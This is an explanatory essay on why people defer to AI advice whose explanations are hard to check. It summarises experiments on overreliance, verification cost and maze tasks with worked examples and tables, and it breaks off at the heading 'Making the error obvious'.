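# Why people defer to AI systems whose explanations are hard to check

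## What does it mean to defer to an AI system, and what was the explanation supposed to prevent?

Many computer systems advise people on decisions that remain the people's responsibility. A program estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital, or a defendant to be arrested again, and a doctor or judge weighs the estimate. A chatbot answers a question about a medicine, and the person who asked decides what to do. Researchers call this AI-advised decision making. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes it in two steps. First, the AI makes a recommendation on a single case, possibly with an explanation. Then a human makes the final decision using the facts of the case, the recommendation and any explanation. To defer is to adopt the recommendation as one's own decision.

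Deferring to a system makes sense when it is right but becomes a problem when it is wrong, and this problem is older than modern AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

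### Counting acceptances

Overreliance means accepting an AI's wrong answers, and the usual measure is the share of those answers that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting its right answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

Take 100 cases in which the AI is right 80 times, and a person who deals with its advice as follows.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
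|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Overreliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Underreliance is 8 out of 80, or 10%. If the person replaces each of the 6 rejected wrong answers with the correct one, the final score is 72 + 6 = 78, two points below the AI's score alone. If the person would have scored 70 alone, the advice helped, but the pair still falls short of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

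A person can catch a fair share of an AI's mistakes and still make the result worse. The final score is the AI's own score, plus the wrong answers the person corrects, minus the right answers the person spoils, which here is 80 + 6 − 8 = 78. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* is overreliance (the share of wrong answers the person accepts) and *u* is underreliance (the share of right answers the person rejects), the person improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *a* × *u*. With 80% accuracy and 10% underreliance, the person has to catch more than 8 of the 20 errors in every hundred answers. With 95% accuracy and the same underreliance, the person can't improve on the AI, because they would spoil 9.5 right answers per hundred and there are only 5 errors to correct.

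The same table supports two opposite diagnoses. Following the AI every time would have scored 80, which suggests that the person followed it too little. Yet 14 of the 22 final errors came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that the person followed it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, treat this contradiction as a defect in the usual definition. They separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right cases. The person in the example accepted 86 answers. If those 86 had included all 80 right answers and only 6 wrong ones, the score would have been 94. Guo and colleagues call this kind of shortfall discrimination loss, and they call the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely reliance loss.

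Some agreement with wrong advice also happens by chance. Someone who ignores the advice and picks at random will match a wrong answer 50% of the time when there are two options and 25% of the time when there are four. An overreliance rate of 70% is therefore 20 points above chance on a yes-or-no task and 45 points above it on a four-option test, so the two results are not equally bad. Agreement above chance does not always indicate deference either, because a person and a classifier can independently misread the same sarcastic review.

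Researchers can avoid this problem by having people answer before they see the advice, then checking which answers they change. Suppose the example is a two-option task, and on 5 of the AI's 20 errors the person had already made the same mistake. On the other 15, the person first answered correctly, then kept that answer 6 times and switched to the AI's answer 9 times. The person therefore gave up a correct answer in 60% of those 15 cases, and the 5 shared mistakes no longer count as deference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this answer-first design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. However, answering first makes people think about the case, which ordinary chatbot use does not require, so these experiments may show less overreliance than the same people would show at work.

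Overreliance on language models is also hard to measure because their output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, which makes it unclear what counts as accepting a wrong answer (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). The experiments with the clearest numbers mostly avoid this problem by using questions with a known answer.

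### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, though people often use "trust" for both. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which trust makes more likely but does not determine. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, and, as Raees and Papangelis point out, someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway.

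Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. Suppose a system is correct on 95% of routine cases and 65% of unusual ones, the two kinds are equally common, and a user expects it to be right 80% of the time on both. The user is right about the system's overall accuracy but doesn't know when to check its answers. The user's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the system can do.

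Questionnaires are a weak guide to how people use AI advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendation (r = .425), accounting for only about 18% of the variation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from AI, describes an experiment in which users of a language-model search tool were more satisfied than users of ordinary search even when their decisions were less accurate. A finding that an explanation increased people's trust in a system therefore doesn't establish how many of its errors they caught.

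### The reason as a warning

Explanations come in several forms. A feature-importance explanation shows which inputs most affected the AI's answer. For a loan application, it might be a bar chart with a long bar for two missed payments and a short one for income. For text, it usually highlights the words that mattered most, such as "flat" and "stale" in a beer review that was classified as negative. A rule-set explanation gives if-then rules that the reader must apply to the case, such as "if the applicant missed two payments this year and owes more than six months' income, refuse." A written rationale gives arguments for the answer in ordinary sentences. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model produces before its final answer. For a question about the total cost of the loan, it might be a page of arithmetic.

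Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a method produces them after the system has answered. Such an explanation can read well without accurately showing how the system reached its answer.

Explanations in all these forms were meant to help people spot a bad answer by showing the bad reason behind it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) write in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that an explanation should help the responsible person know when to be sceptical, for instance when it doesn't "make sense". If a classifier labels a review positive and highlights "great" in the phrase "a great disappointment", the reader can see the mistake at a glance. But the reader has to look at the explanation, the flaw has to show in it, and the reader still has to find a better answer after rejecting the first one.

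Early experiments seemed to support this hope, because people who were given explanations made more accurate decisions than people working alone. But Bansal and colleagues noticed that in almost all of these experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. When the gap is that wide, anything that makes people copy the AI more will raise their accuracy, even if they never examine its reasons. We therefore can't tell from the higher accuracy in these experiments whether people checked the AI's answers or simply deferred to it.

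### A test with an AI no better than the people

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI did about as well as an average participant. Their study, presented in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, did more than any other to cast doubt on the original hope. The three tasks were judging whether a beer review was mostly positive or negative, doing the same for Amazon book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

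| Task | Questions | Options | AI alone | People alone (pilot) | Recruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 2 | 84% | 87% | 566 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 2 | 84% | 85% | 552 |
| LSAT | 20 | 4 | 65% | 67% | 508 |

In total, 1,626 people were recruited, all from the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. After screening, about 100 remained in each condition. One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which covered the top answer, the top two answers, or, in an "adaptive" version, the top answer plus the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low. In the review tasks, the explanations were highlights, some chosen by an automatic post-hoc method called LIME and others by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, a researcher condensed the correct explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences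 and wrote a supporting argument in the same tone for every wrong option.

The pay scheme discouraged copying the AI on the reviews, where the extra bonuses began above 90% accuracy and the AI was 84% accurate. It discouraged copying less on the LSAT questions, where matching the AI's 65% accuracy would have cleared two of the three bonus thresholds.

In the main experiment, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy on beer reviews. They reached 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence score, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding highlights for the top answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different from 89% (p = .24). In all three tasks, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but this was true even without explanations. Adding explanations, including the adaptive version and the hand-picked highlights, did not significantly improve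 accuracy.

Overall accuracy stayed flat, but on beer reviews and the LSAT, an explanation of the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not its answer was correct. People remember the study for this finding, but it calls for some caution, because the formal tests concern total accuracy and the AI made only 8 errors among the 50 reviews in each set and 7 among the LSAT questions. The LSAT result also depends on wrong answers that came with well-made arguments. That makes it a hard test of whether explanations help people catch errors, though perhaps a fair one for today's fluent language models.

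Book reviews showed the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on these reviews were easy for humans to spot, and since participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, they could see the AI fail and discount it. In a coded sample of their comments, 30% of participants on book reviews described mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. Explanations therefore do not always push people to agree with an AI, because obvious mistakes and quick feedback can outweigh their effect.

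When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT data, they found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Telling people to trust the AI a little less would therefore have helped only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and no type of explanation significantly reduced that loss.

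The participants were crowdworkers doing short tasks with a text classifier, which is very different from a doctor reading a chatbot's answer. But later evidence supports the same conclusion. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, which found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI systems performed together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with natural-language explanations, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one. The difference was not significant (p = .515). A modest effect in either direction is still possible, but the result gives no evidence that explanations helped people catch more errors.

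The comments that Bansal and colleagues collected hint at why. In the coded sample, 138 participants (42%) mentioned using the explanations at all. Some used the highlights to skim the review faster. Only 17 (5%) described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT the share was 2%, which the researchers attributed to explanations being harder to verify on a harder task. Fok and Weld later developed a general theory that explanations help a decision only as far as they let a person verify the answer. In maze experiments described in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), overreliance did fall when the explanation made the AI's error easy to see.

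## What makes an explanation easy or hard to check?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can be short, clear and true to the way the AI works and still be useless if it doesn't let a person find out whether the particular answer is right. Its usefulness depends on the verification cost, meaning the time, effort and knowledge a person needs to check the answer using the explanation. If checking takes as much as solving the problem from scratch, the explanation has saved no work, and the person has to trust the AI blindly or ignore it.

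### Slow to find, quick to confirm

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, a solution that may take very long to find but is quick to confirm. Suppose a drawing has 20 dots, some of them joined by lines, and you want to know whether the dots can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. There are about 3.5 billion ways to colour the dots, and with every known method, the search can grow exponentially with the number of dots. But anyone can confirm a finished colouring by checking each line once.

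A maze gives people a similar problem. The question is whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and without help a person may have to explore every dead end. If the AI answers yes and highlights a path, the person only has to follow it and see that it crosses no wall. The work then depends on the length of the path and not on the size of the maze. (Computers solve mazes far more easily than the colouring problem, so the comparison holds only for the gap between finding and confirming.)

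Even a poor AI can help if people can easily check its answers. In an invented example from the same paper, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both accept the AI's right answers and classify the remaining images themselves, so Avery scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% and Blake scores 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%. In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's, together they score *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, which is higher than either scores alone unless one is always right or always wrong.

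The formula assumes that people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is often false. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model with the majority answer of several people on questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The people were right on about half of all the questions, but on less than a third of those the model got wrong. So a person who catches an error still has to solve a problem that is probably harder than average.

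The highlighted path also has a weakness that Fok and Weld call one-sided verifiability. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the maze has a solution. If it crosses a wall, another path may still exist, so the person can't tell whether the AI's "yes" is right. And if the AI says that the maze has no solution, it has no path to highlight. Confirming a "no" takes different evidence, such as an unbroken line of wall that cuts the entrance off from the exit.

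Small changes to the question can make the same kind of explanation much less useful. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the person has to say which exit is closest to the entrance by a valid path. Highlighting a path to one exit no longer helps much, because the person knows nothing about the other two. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three would solve this. People could then compare the three lengths, but they would still have to trust the AI that each path is the shortest to its exit, unless the maze has only one route to each. An incomplete explanation can still help, since a highlight that covers 90% of a path leaves only a short stretch to find. The paper does not test these predictions.

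Partial checks can also miss errors that only a longer check would find. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which a model judges whether a stretch of DNA could code for a protein. Some wrong candidates meet several conditions that are quick to test and fail only on a longer scan. Someone might conclude that an answer "seems fine" after a glance for plausibility, a quick check or a full recalculation, but these rule out different errors.

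### Evidence for the answer, or a description of the model

Most explanations that researchers have tested describe which inputs influenced the AI. Unlike a path through a maze, such a description isn't evidence that the AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two highlighted texts.

When an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, it can answer "Ulm, Germany" and highlight the sentence in a biography that says so. If the reader trusts the biography, that sentence settles the question, and they can ignore the rest of the page. Highlights are less useful for checking whether an AI has correctly labeled a film review as positive or negative. Suppose a review praises the special effects, then complains about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible, but the AI labels it positive. Highlights on the early praise may accurately show what led the AI to that label,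 and the praise really is in the review, so nothing looks wrong. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the parts without highlights, which means doing the whole task themselves.

A highlighted explanation is easier to check when the highlighted part is enough to settle the question. One sentence can establish where someone was born, but a review's verdict depends on the whole review. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the format doesn't determine how easy they are to check.

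*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) makes a related distinction between the transparency of a system and the verifiability of a particular piece of advice. Its AI checked claims by splitting them into smaller facts and retrieving documents for each one. Users could see how it had split a claim, which made the process transparent, and they could open the documents to check the result.

A description of the model can still expose a glaring error. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark on the scan outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, for two reasons. An AI often reaches a wrong answer for a credible reason, as with the film review. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, so someone who rejects the answer because of its explanation makes a new mistake. Even a reader who avoids that mistake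 has learned only that the explanation is bad, and still has to solve the problem.

### Why faithfulness is a separate matter

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the AI reached its answer. Many critics object that post-hoc explanations are not faithful. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether people can verify the answer.

Suppose an AI guesses the factors of 8,633 and then writes out 89 × 97 = 8,633. The explanation is unfaithful because the AI didn't get the answer by multiplying, but anyone who can multiply can use it to confirm the answer. Conversely, a complete printout of the numerical weights in a large linear model would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to judge whether a given applicant will repay a loan.

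The argument is weaker when a person uses the same system many times, because Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may then help people learn what the AI does well and badly. Faithfulness also matters more when no explanation could show whether the AI's answer is right. A loan officer who can't know whether an applicant will repay may still want to know that the model relied mainly on the applicant's postcode, and an unfaithful explanation could hide this.

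### The evidence from earlier experiments

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from 25 papers. For each task, they record whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Task entries | Could people verify the answer? | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | No | No |
| 3 | No | Ambiguous |
| 5 | Yes | Yes |

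The tasks in the 21 failures include predicting who will reoffend, who earns a high income and which reviews are fake. The explanation showed feature importance in 17 of them. The five successes are a trivia game, questions answered from Wikipedia, the maze experiments, and two question-answering tasks in which people could interact with a language model. Two of the three ambiguous entries come from Bansal and colleagues, and the third comes from a study of image classification. They are ambiguous because the person and the AI together did better than either alone even without explanations.

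The pattern's perfect fit with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew how each experiment had turned out when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They give no independent measure of verifiability, such as how long readers take to confirm an answer with and without the explanation. Without one, there is a risk of judging an explanation verifiable because it worked.

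The successful experiments also differed from the failures in other ways. They mostly used questions with definite answers, while many of the failures asked people to predict what someone would do. Two of the five successes let people question the AI rather than only read its explanation. In two entries on long documents, people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of written rationales, which were fixed in one version and interactive in the other. Only the interactive version succeeded, and it is also the only one of the two classed as verifiable. The difference may come from verification or from the conversation itself.

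Feedback may also affect whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI mainly when people learned afterwards whether their decisions had been right. People might use this feedback to learn which explanations tend to come with errors, even if they can't verify any single answer. But feedback isn't sufficient on its own, since participants in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues received it after every answer and explanations still didn't improve their accuracy.

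Complementary performance is itself a debatable measure. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) objects that researchers define it only by comparing accuracy after the fact and leave out what it takes to achieve the gain. Judged by accuracy alone, a long exchange with a chatbot that raised accuracy by one point would count as a success, while an explanation that let people reach the same accuracy in half the time would count as a failure, even though it would be useful.

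Some later evidence on verification effort comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave 46 people a language model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy was 17.4 points higher than for people working alone where the model was right (p = .006) and 5.3 points higher where it was wrong, which was not significant (p = .213). Reading through individual cases, the researchers found that suggestions helped most when they made verification easier, for instance by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. On tedious tasks, people used wrong suggestions as a shortcut. These findings agree with the theory, but they again come from reading cases after the results were in. The comparison group saw neither answers nor explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations themselves contributed.

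The theory needs a way to measure whether an explanation helps people judge an answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Justified or Just Convincing?* They ask raters whether an answer is correct, with and without the AI's justification. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether raters judged it correctly without the justification, and give each group equal weight in the score. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, no better than guessing, however accurate the AI is.

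They also ran a small trial with 19 undergraduates and 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each student judged eight answers in each condition, so the gap is about 4 judgments out of 152. That is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. In a much larger comparison, where Zhu and colleagues used language models as the raters, the most accurate AI systems tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because they scored worse on their wrong answers. It is unknown whether human readers would show the same pattern, but a more accurate AI evidently does not always write justifications that are easier to check.

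### When there is no answer to check

Many of the decisions people most want AI advice on have no answer that anyone could confirm at the time. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details. The AI predicts that neither applicant will default, but one does. By the usual definition, accepting the prediction was appropriate for the applicant who repaid and overreliance for the one who defaulted, although no one could have told the two cases apart. No explanation could have revealed the error, because the cause of the default was not in the application.

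For such tasks, they propose judging people by their strategy instead of the outcome. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an uncertain person should follow the AI, even in the rare case when it turns out to be wrong. This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to defer in general, but it requires knowing the AI's track record and doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The theory therefore implies that better explanations can do little to catch errors in predicting reoffending or loan default, two of the standard tasks in this research.

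### What the reader already knows

Whether someone can check an explanation also depends on what they know. Someone who doesn't know that a path may not cross a wall can't check a route through a maze. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They varied how hard each decision was while keeping the task and the type of explanation the same.

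Two hundred people recruited online, nearly all with a university degree, read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They first judged 9 biographies alone, then 19 with suggestions from an AI, 5 of which were wrong. For 97 participants, each suggestion came with highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The other 103 saw only the suggestions. Nobody learned whether their answers were right.

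The analysis covered 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified. Each participant judged some of these alone and others with the AI, so the researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when working alone. If *s* is the share who chose the most popular profession, difficulty is 1 − (*s* − 0.2)/0.8. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. One easy biography described a woman with a degree in elementary education who had begun her career at an elementary school, and the AI called her a professor. A hard one described the founder of a centre that helped children with learning difficulties. The correct label was teacher, but the AI chose psychologist. Reading that biography more carefully wouldn't help much because the text fits both answers, whereas people can solve a difficult maze with enough effort.

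The rates below are the share of an average participant's answers that matched the AI's wrong answer, calculated from the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Biographies | Without AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Agreement was 8 points lower with highlights on the easy biographies, 5 points lower on the medium ones and 3 points higher on the hard ones. The overall trend for highlights to help less as difficulty rose was statistically significant (p = .039), but the difference between the two groups was not significant at any of the three levels (p = .141, .21 and .585). The same trend was not significant for how often people chose the correct profession (p = .118). The researchers had also expected highlights to make no difference on easy decisions,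 so they had not predicted the main finding.

On hard biographies, people without AI chose the AI's wrong answer half the time, so a large part of the agreement there was shared error rather than deference. Seeing the AI's answer raised agreement by 17 points on easy biographies and by 22 on medium and hard ones, so people followed the AI only somewhat more on hard cases. They were also less likely to be right to begin with, and highlights gave them no way to find out whether they were.

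The experiment used only three easy and three hard biographies, so it can't establish how large these effects are, but their direction is consistent with the theory. Highlights help a reader who already has a good idea of the answer and can see that the AI's reasons don't fit it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such explanations suit people who supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation. For hard decisions, they suggest giving people evidence from the field itself, such as medical studies relevant to a diagnosis.

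### The components of verification cost

Psychologists studied the same problem in groups long before AI. Fok and Weld recount that a group can solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member has the solution and can demonstrate it to the others. This requires a shared system of words or symbols, enough information to settle the question, and listeners who know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member with the answer also needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Similar conditions apply to an AI's explanation, and they suggest that the effort of checking one has four components.

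An explanation takes longer to check when there is more to read, including whatever part of the case it refers to. One sentence about Einstein's birthplace takes little time, while a film review whose verdict depends on every paragraph takes much more. Each person who checks the explanation has to do this reading again. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) makes the same point about scientific papers, where an author structures an argument once and every reader has to reconstruct it.

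Translating an explanation means turning it into a claim about the case at hand. A path highlighted on the maze needs almost no translation, but a rule set or formula needs much more because the reader must work out what each condition or symbol means and whether it applies to the case.

Checking an explanation can require searching for evidence it doesn't contain. Zhu and colleagues note that a reader can check a calculation for inconsistencies within the text, but each claim in a factual justification needs outside confirmation. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), where AI agents checked articles of machine-written misinformation, web searches made up about two-thirds of the cost of checking. Some articles cost about 0.1 cents to generate and more than 20 cents to check. These figures cover software only, not the time a person would spend.

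Background knowledge is what the reader must already know to recognise a right answer or a wrong step. Unlike the other components, readers may not gain it by spending more time on the explanation. A patient can read all of an explanation for a diagnosis, look up each term and find the studies it cites, and still not know whether a specialist would accept the conclusion.

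## When do people decide that checking is not worth the effort?

Even when an explanation lets people check an AI's answer, they may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. For example, someone who could trace a path through a maze in a minute may decide that one more right answer isn't worth that minute. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is at least partly a choice of this kind.

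Vasconcelos and colleagues borrow from behavioural economics the idea that people make a mental effort when they expect it to be worthwhile. A person who receives AI advice can accept it, verify it, or ignore it and solve the task alone. Each option has drawbacks, such as the time and effort it takes, and benefits, such as money or the satisfaction of being right. People tend to pick the option that seems to offer the best balance. For example, they rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would be embarrassing. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh these factors subconsciously, so the evidence has to come from how people behave when the drawbacks and benefits change.

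On this account, explanations may have failed in many earlier experiments because checking them saved little work. On the LSAT questions that Bansal and colleagues used, reading the AI's argument took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another experiment, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained its estimate by listing the ingredients, but judging the calories in each ingredient was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

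### What a check is worth

When an AI is usually right, checking its answers may justify little effort. Suppose a right answer is worth *V*, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 0.8*V* on average. A check that catches and corrects every error raises this to *V*, so it is worthwhile only if the person values the effort it takes at less than 0.2*V*. With a bonus of 50 cents for each right answer, that limit is 10 cents, and with a 1-cent bonus it is 0.2 cents.

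The people in the maze experiments described below earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If they valued their time at that rate, the larger bonus would justify 30 seconds of checking per maze and the smaller one about half a second.

Many checks catch only some errors. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *d* is the share of its errors that a check catches and corrects, the check is worth at most (1 − *a*) × *d* × *V*.

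| AI's accuracy | Errors caught and corrected | Most a check is worth at a 50-cent bonus | At a 1-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | All | 10 cents | 0.2 cents |
| 80% | Half | 5 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 95% | All | 2.5 cents | 0.05 cents |
| 95% | Half | 1.25 cents | 0.025 cents |

Checking can also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose an AI is 80% accurate, each right answer earns 50 cents, and a check catches half of the AI's errors but makes the person reject 5% of its right answers. Catching errors gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5 cents per case, and rejecting right answers loses 0.8 × 0.05 × 50 = 2 cents, so the check is worth 3 cents per case.

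People can also skip the AI's advice and solve the task themselves. Suppose the bonus is 50 cents, the AI is 80% accurate, and a person who finds an error has to solve the maze from scratch. On an easy maze, suppose solving takes 3 cents' worth of effort, checking a highlighted path takes 2 cents, and checking written directions takes 4 cents. On a hard maze, these rise to 15, 4 and 13 cents. These effort figures are invented, and the example assumes that checking and solving always work. The table shows each option's average earnings after subtracting effort.

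| | Accept | Solve alone | Check a highlighted path | Check written directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 40 cents | 47 cents | 47.4 cents | 45.4 cents |
| Hard maze | 40 cents | 35 cents | 43 cents | 34 cents |

On the easy maze, the person does well by solving it alone, and the highlighted path adds less than half a cent. On the hard maze, accepting the AI's answer without checking is the best option unless the path is highlighted. Written directions don't change the decision because checking them takes almost as much effort as solving the maze. If the AI were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer on the hard maze would earn 47.5 cents and checking the highlighted path would earn 45.25 cents, so the person wouldn't use even the clear explanation.

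### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies.

The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50). Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Participants first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They received no such feedback in the main part, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. Participants could earn bonuses only in the last two experiments.

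The first experiment had 340 participants, half of whom saw highlighted paths. Within each half, 85 people worked on small and medium mazes and 85 on large ones. The small and medium group did 30 mazes, 6 of them with wrong suggestions, and the large group did half as many.

Among people who saw no explanation, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on large mazes but made no clear difference on small ones. In an unplanned analysis, it also made people more accurate on large mazes.

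The researchers had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too, but the evidence for one was too weak to count. (A chart caption in an earlier workshop paper, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, claims that reduction anyway, which contradicts the paper's own text.)

The table gives the main differences in overreliance from the first, second and fourth experiments. Positive numbers mean more overreliance in the condition named first. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat a difference as real when the 95% interval excludes zero.

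| Comparison | Mazes | Difference (model coefficient) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Small | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation vs highlighted path | Large | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions vs highlighted path | Large | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
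| 1-cent vs 50-cent bonus | Large | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. They appear to be log-odds. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path, and someone who would accept 50% of wrong answers with the path would accept about 85% without it.

The estimated benefit of the highlighted path grows with the size of the maze, as the account predicts. But the intervals overlap, and the researchers did not test directly whether the path helped more on large mazes than on small ones. The pattern also has another possible explanation. The researchers kept only small mazes that all six people in a pre-test had solved, so participants probably accepted few wrong answers on them even without the path. The path therefore couldn't have reduced overreliance much on those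 mazes, whatever the reason people defer.

The researchers also predicted that the effect of the path on large mazes would depend on people's need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. They found no clear sign of this (0.35, with an interval from −0.76 to 1.49), and suggest that the large mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking accepted the AI's answer. In the medium mazes, the path made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition. That would make sense if these people were checking anyway, but it needs a new test because the analysis was unplanned and done only after the first experiment was over.

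### The same path in words

The second experiment changed how hard the explanation was to use. Another 170 people received the AI's path as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down", beside the maze. The researchers compared them with the 170 people from the first experiment who had seen the path highlighted.

Overreliance was higher with the written directions than with the highlighted path on both medium and large mazes. The two explanations describe the same path, so the difference can't come from their content. A reader of the directions has to find each step on the maze and keep their place, while the highlight shows the path on the maze itself. The researchers collected the data for the two groups at different times, so differences between the groups could have contributed to the result, but the effect was about the same size for both maze sizes.

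People who received written directions overrelied on the AI about as much as people who received no explanation, whatever the size of the maze. On large mazes, the estimates for the two conditions differ by only 0.13 on the scale used in the table. The directions did not help people catch errors, but they did not add trust either. If simply having an explanation had made the AI seem more credible, the directions should have increased overreliance.

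This comparison was unplanned and could have missed a small increase in trust. A list of turns also lacks the persuasiveness of a well-written paragraph, so prose may affect people differently. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people relied on an AI's answers more when they received an explanation written by a language model than when they had only the source document. They also relied more on answers that were hard to validate, which the researchers suggest may reflect a wish to avoid effort. Avoiding effort can't fully explain the results, because people who had only the document could also have saved effort by accepting the answers.

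### Making the error obvious

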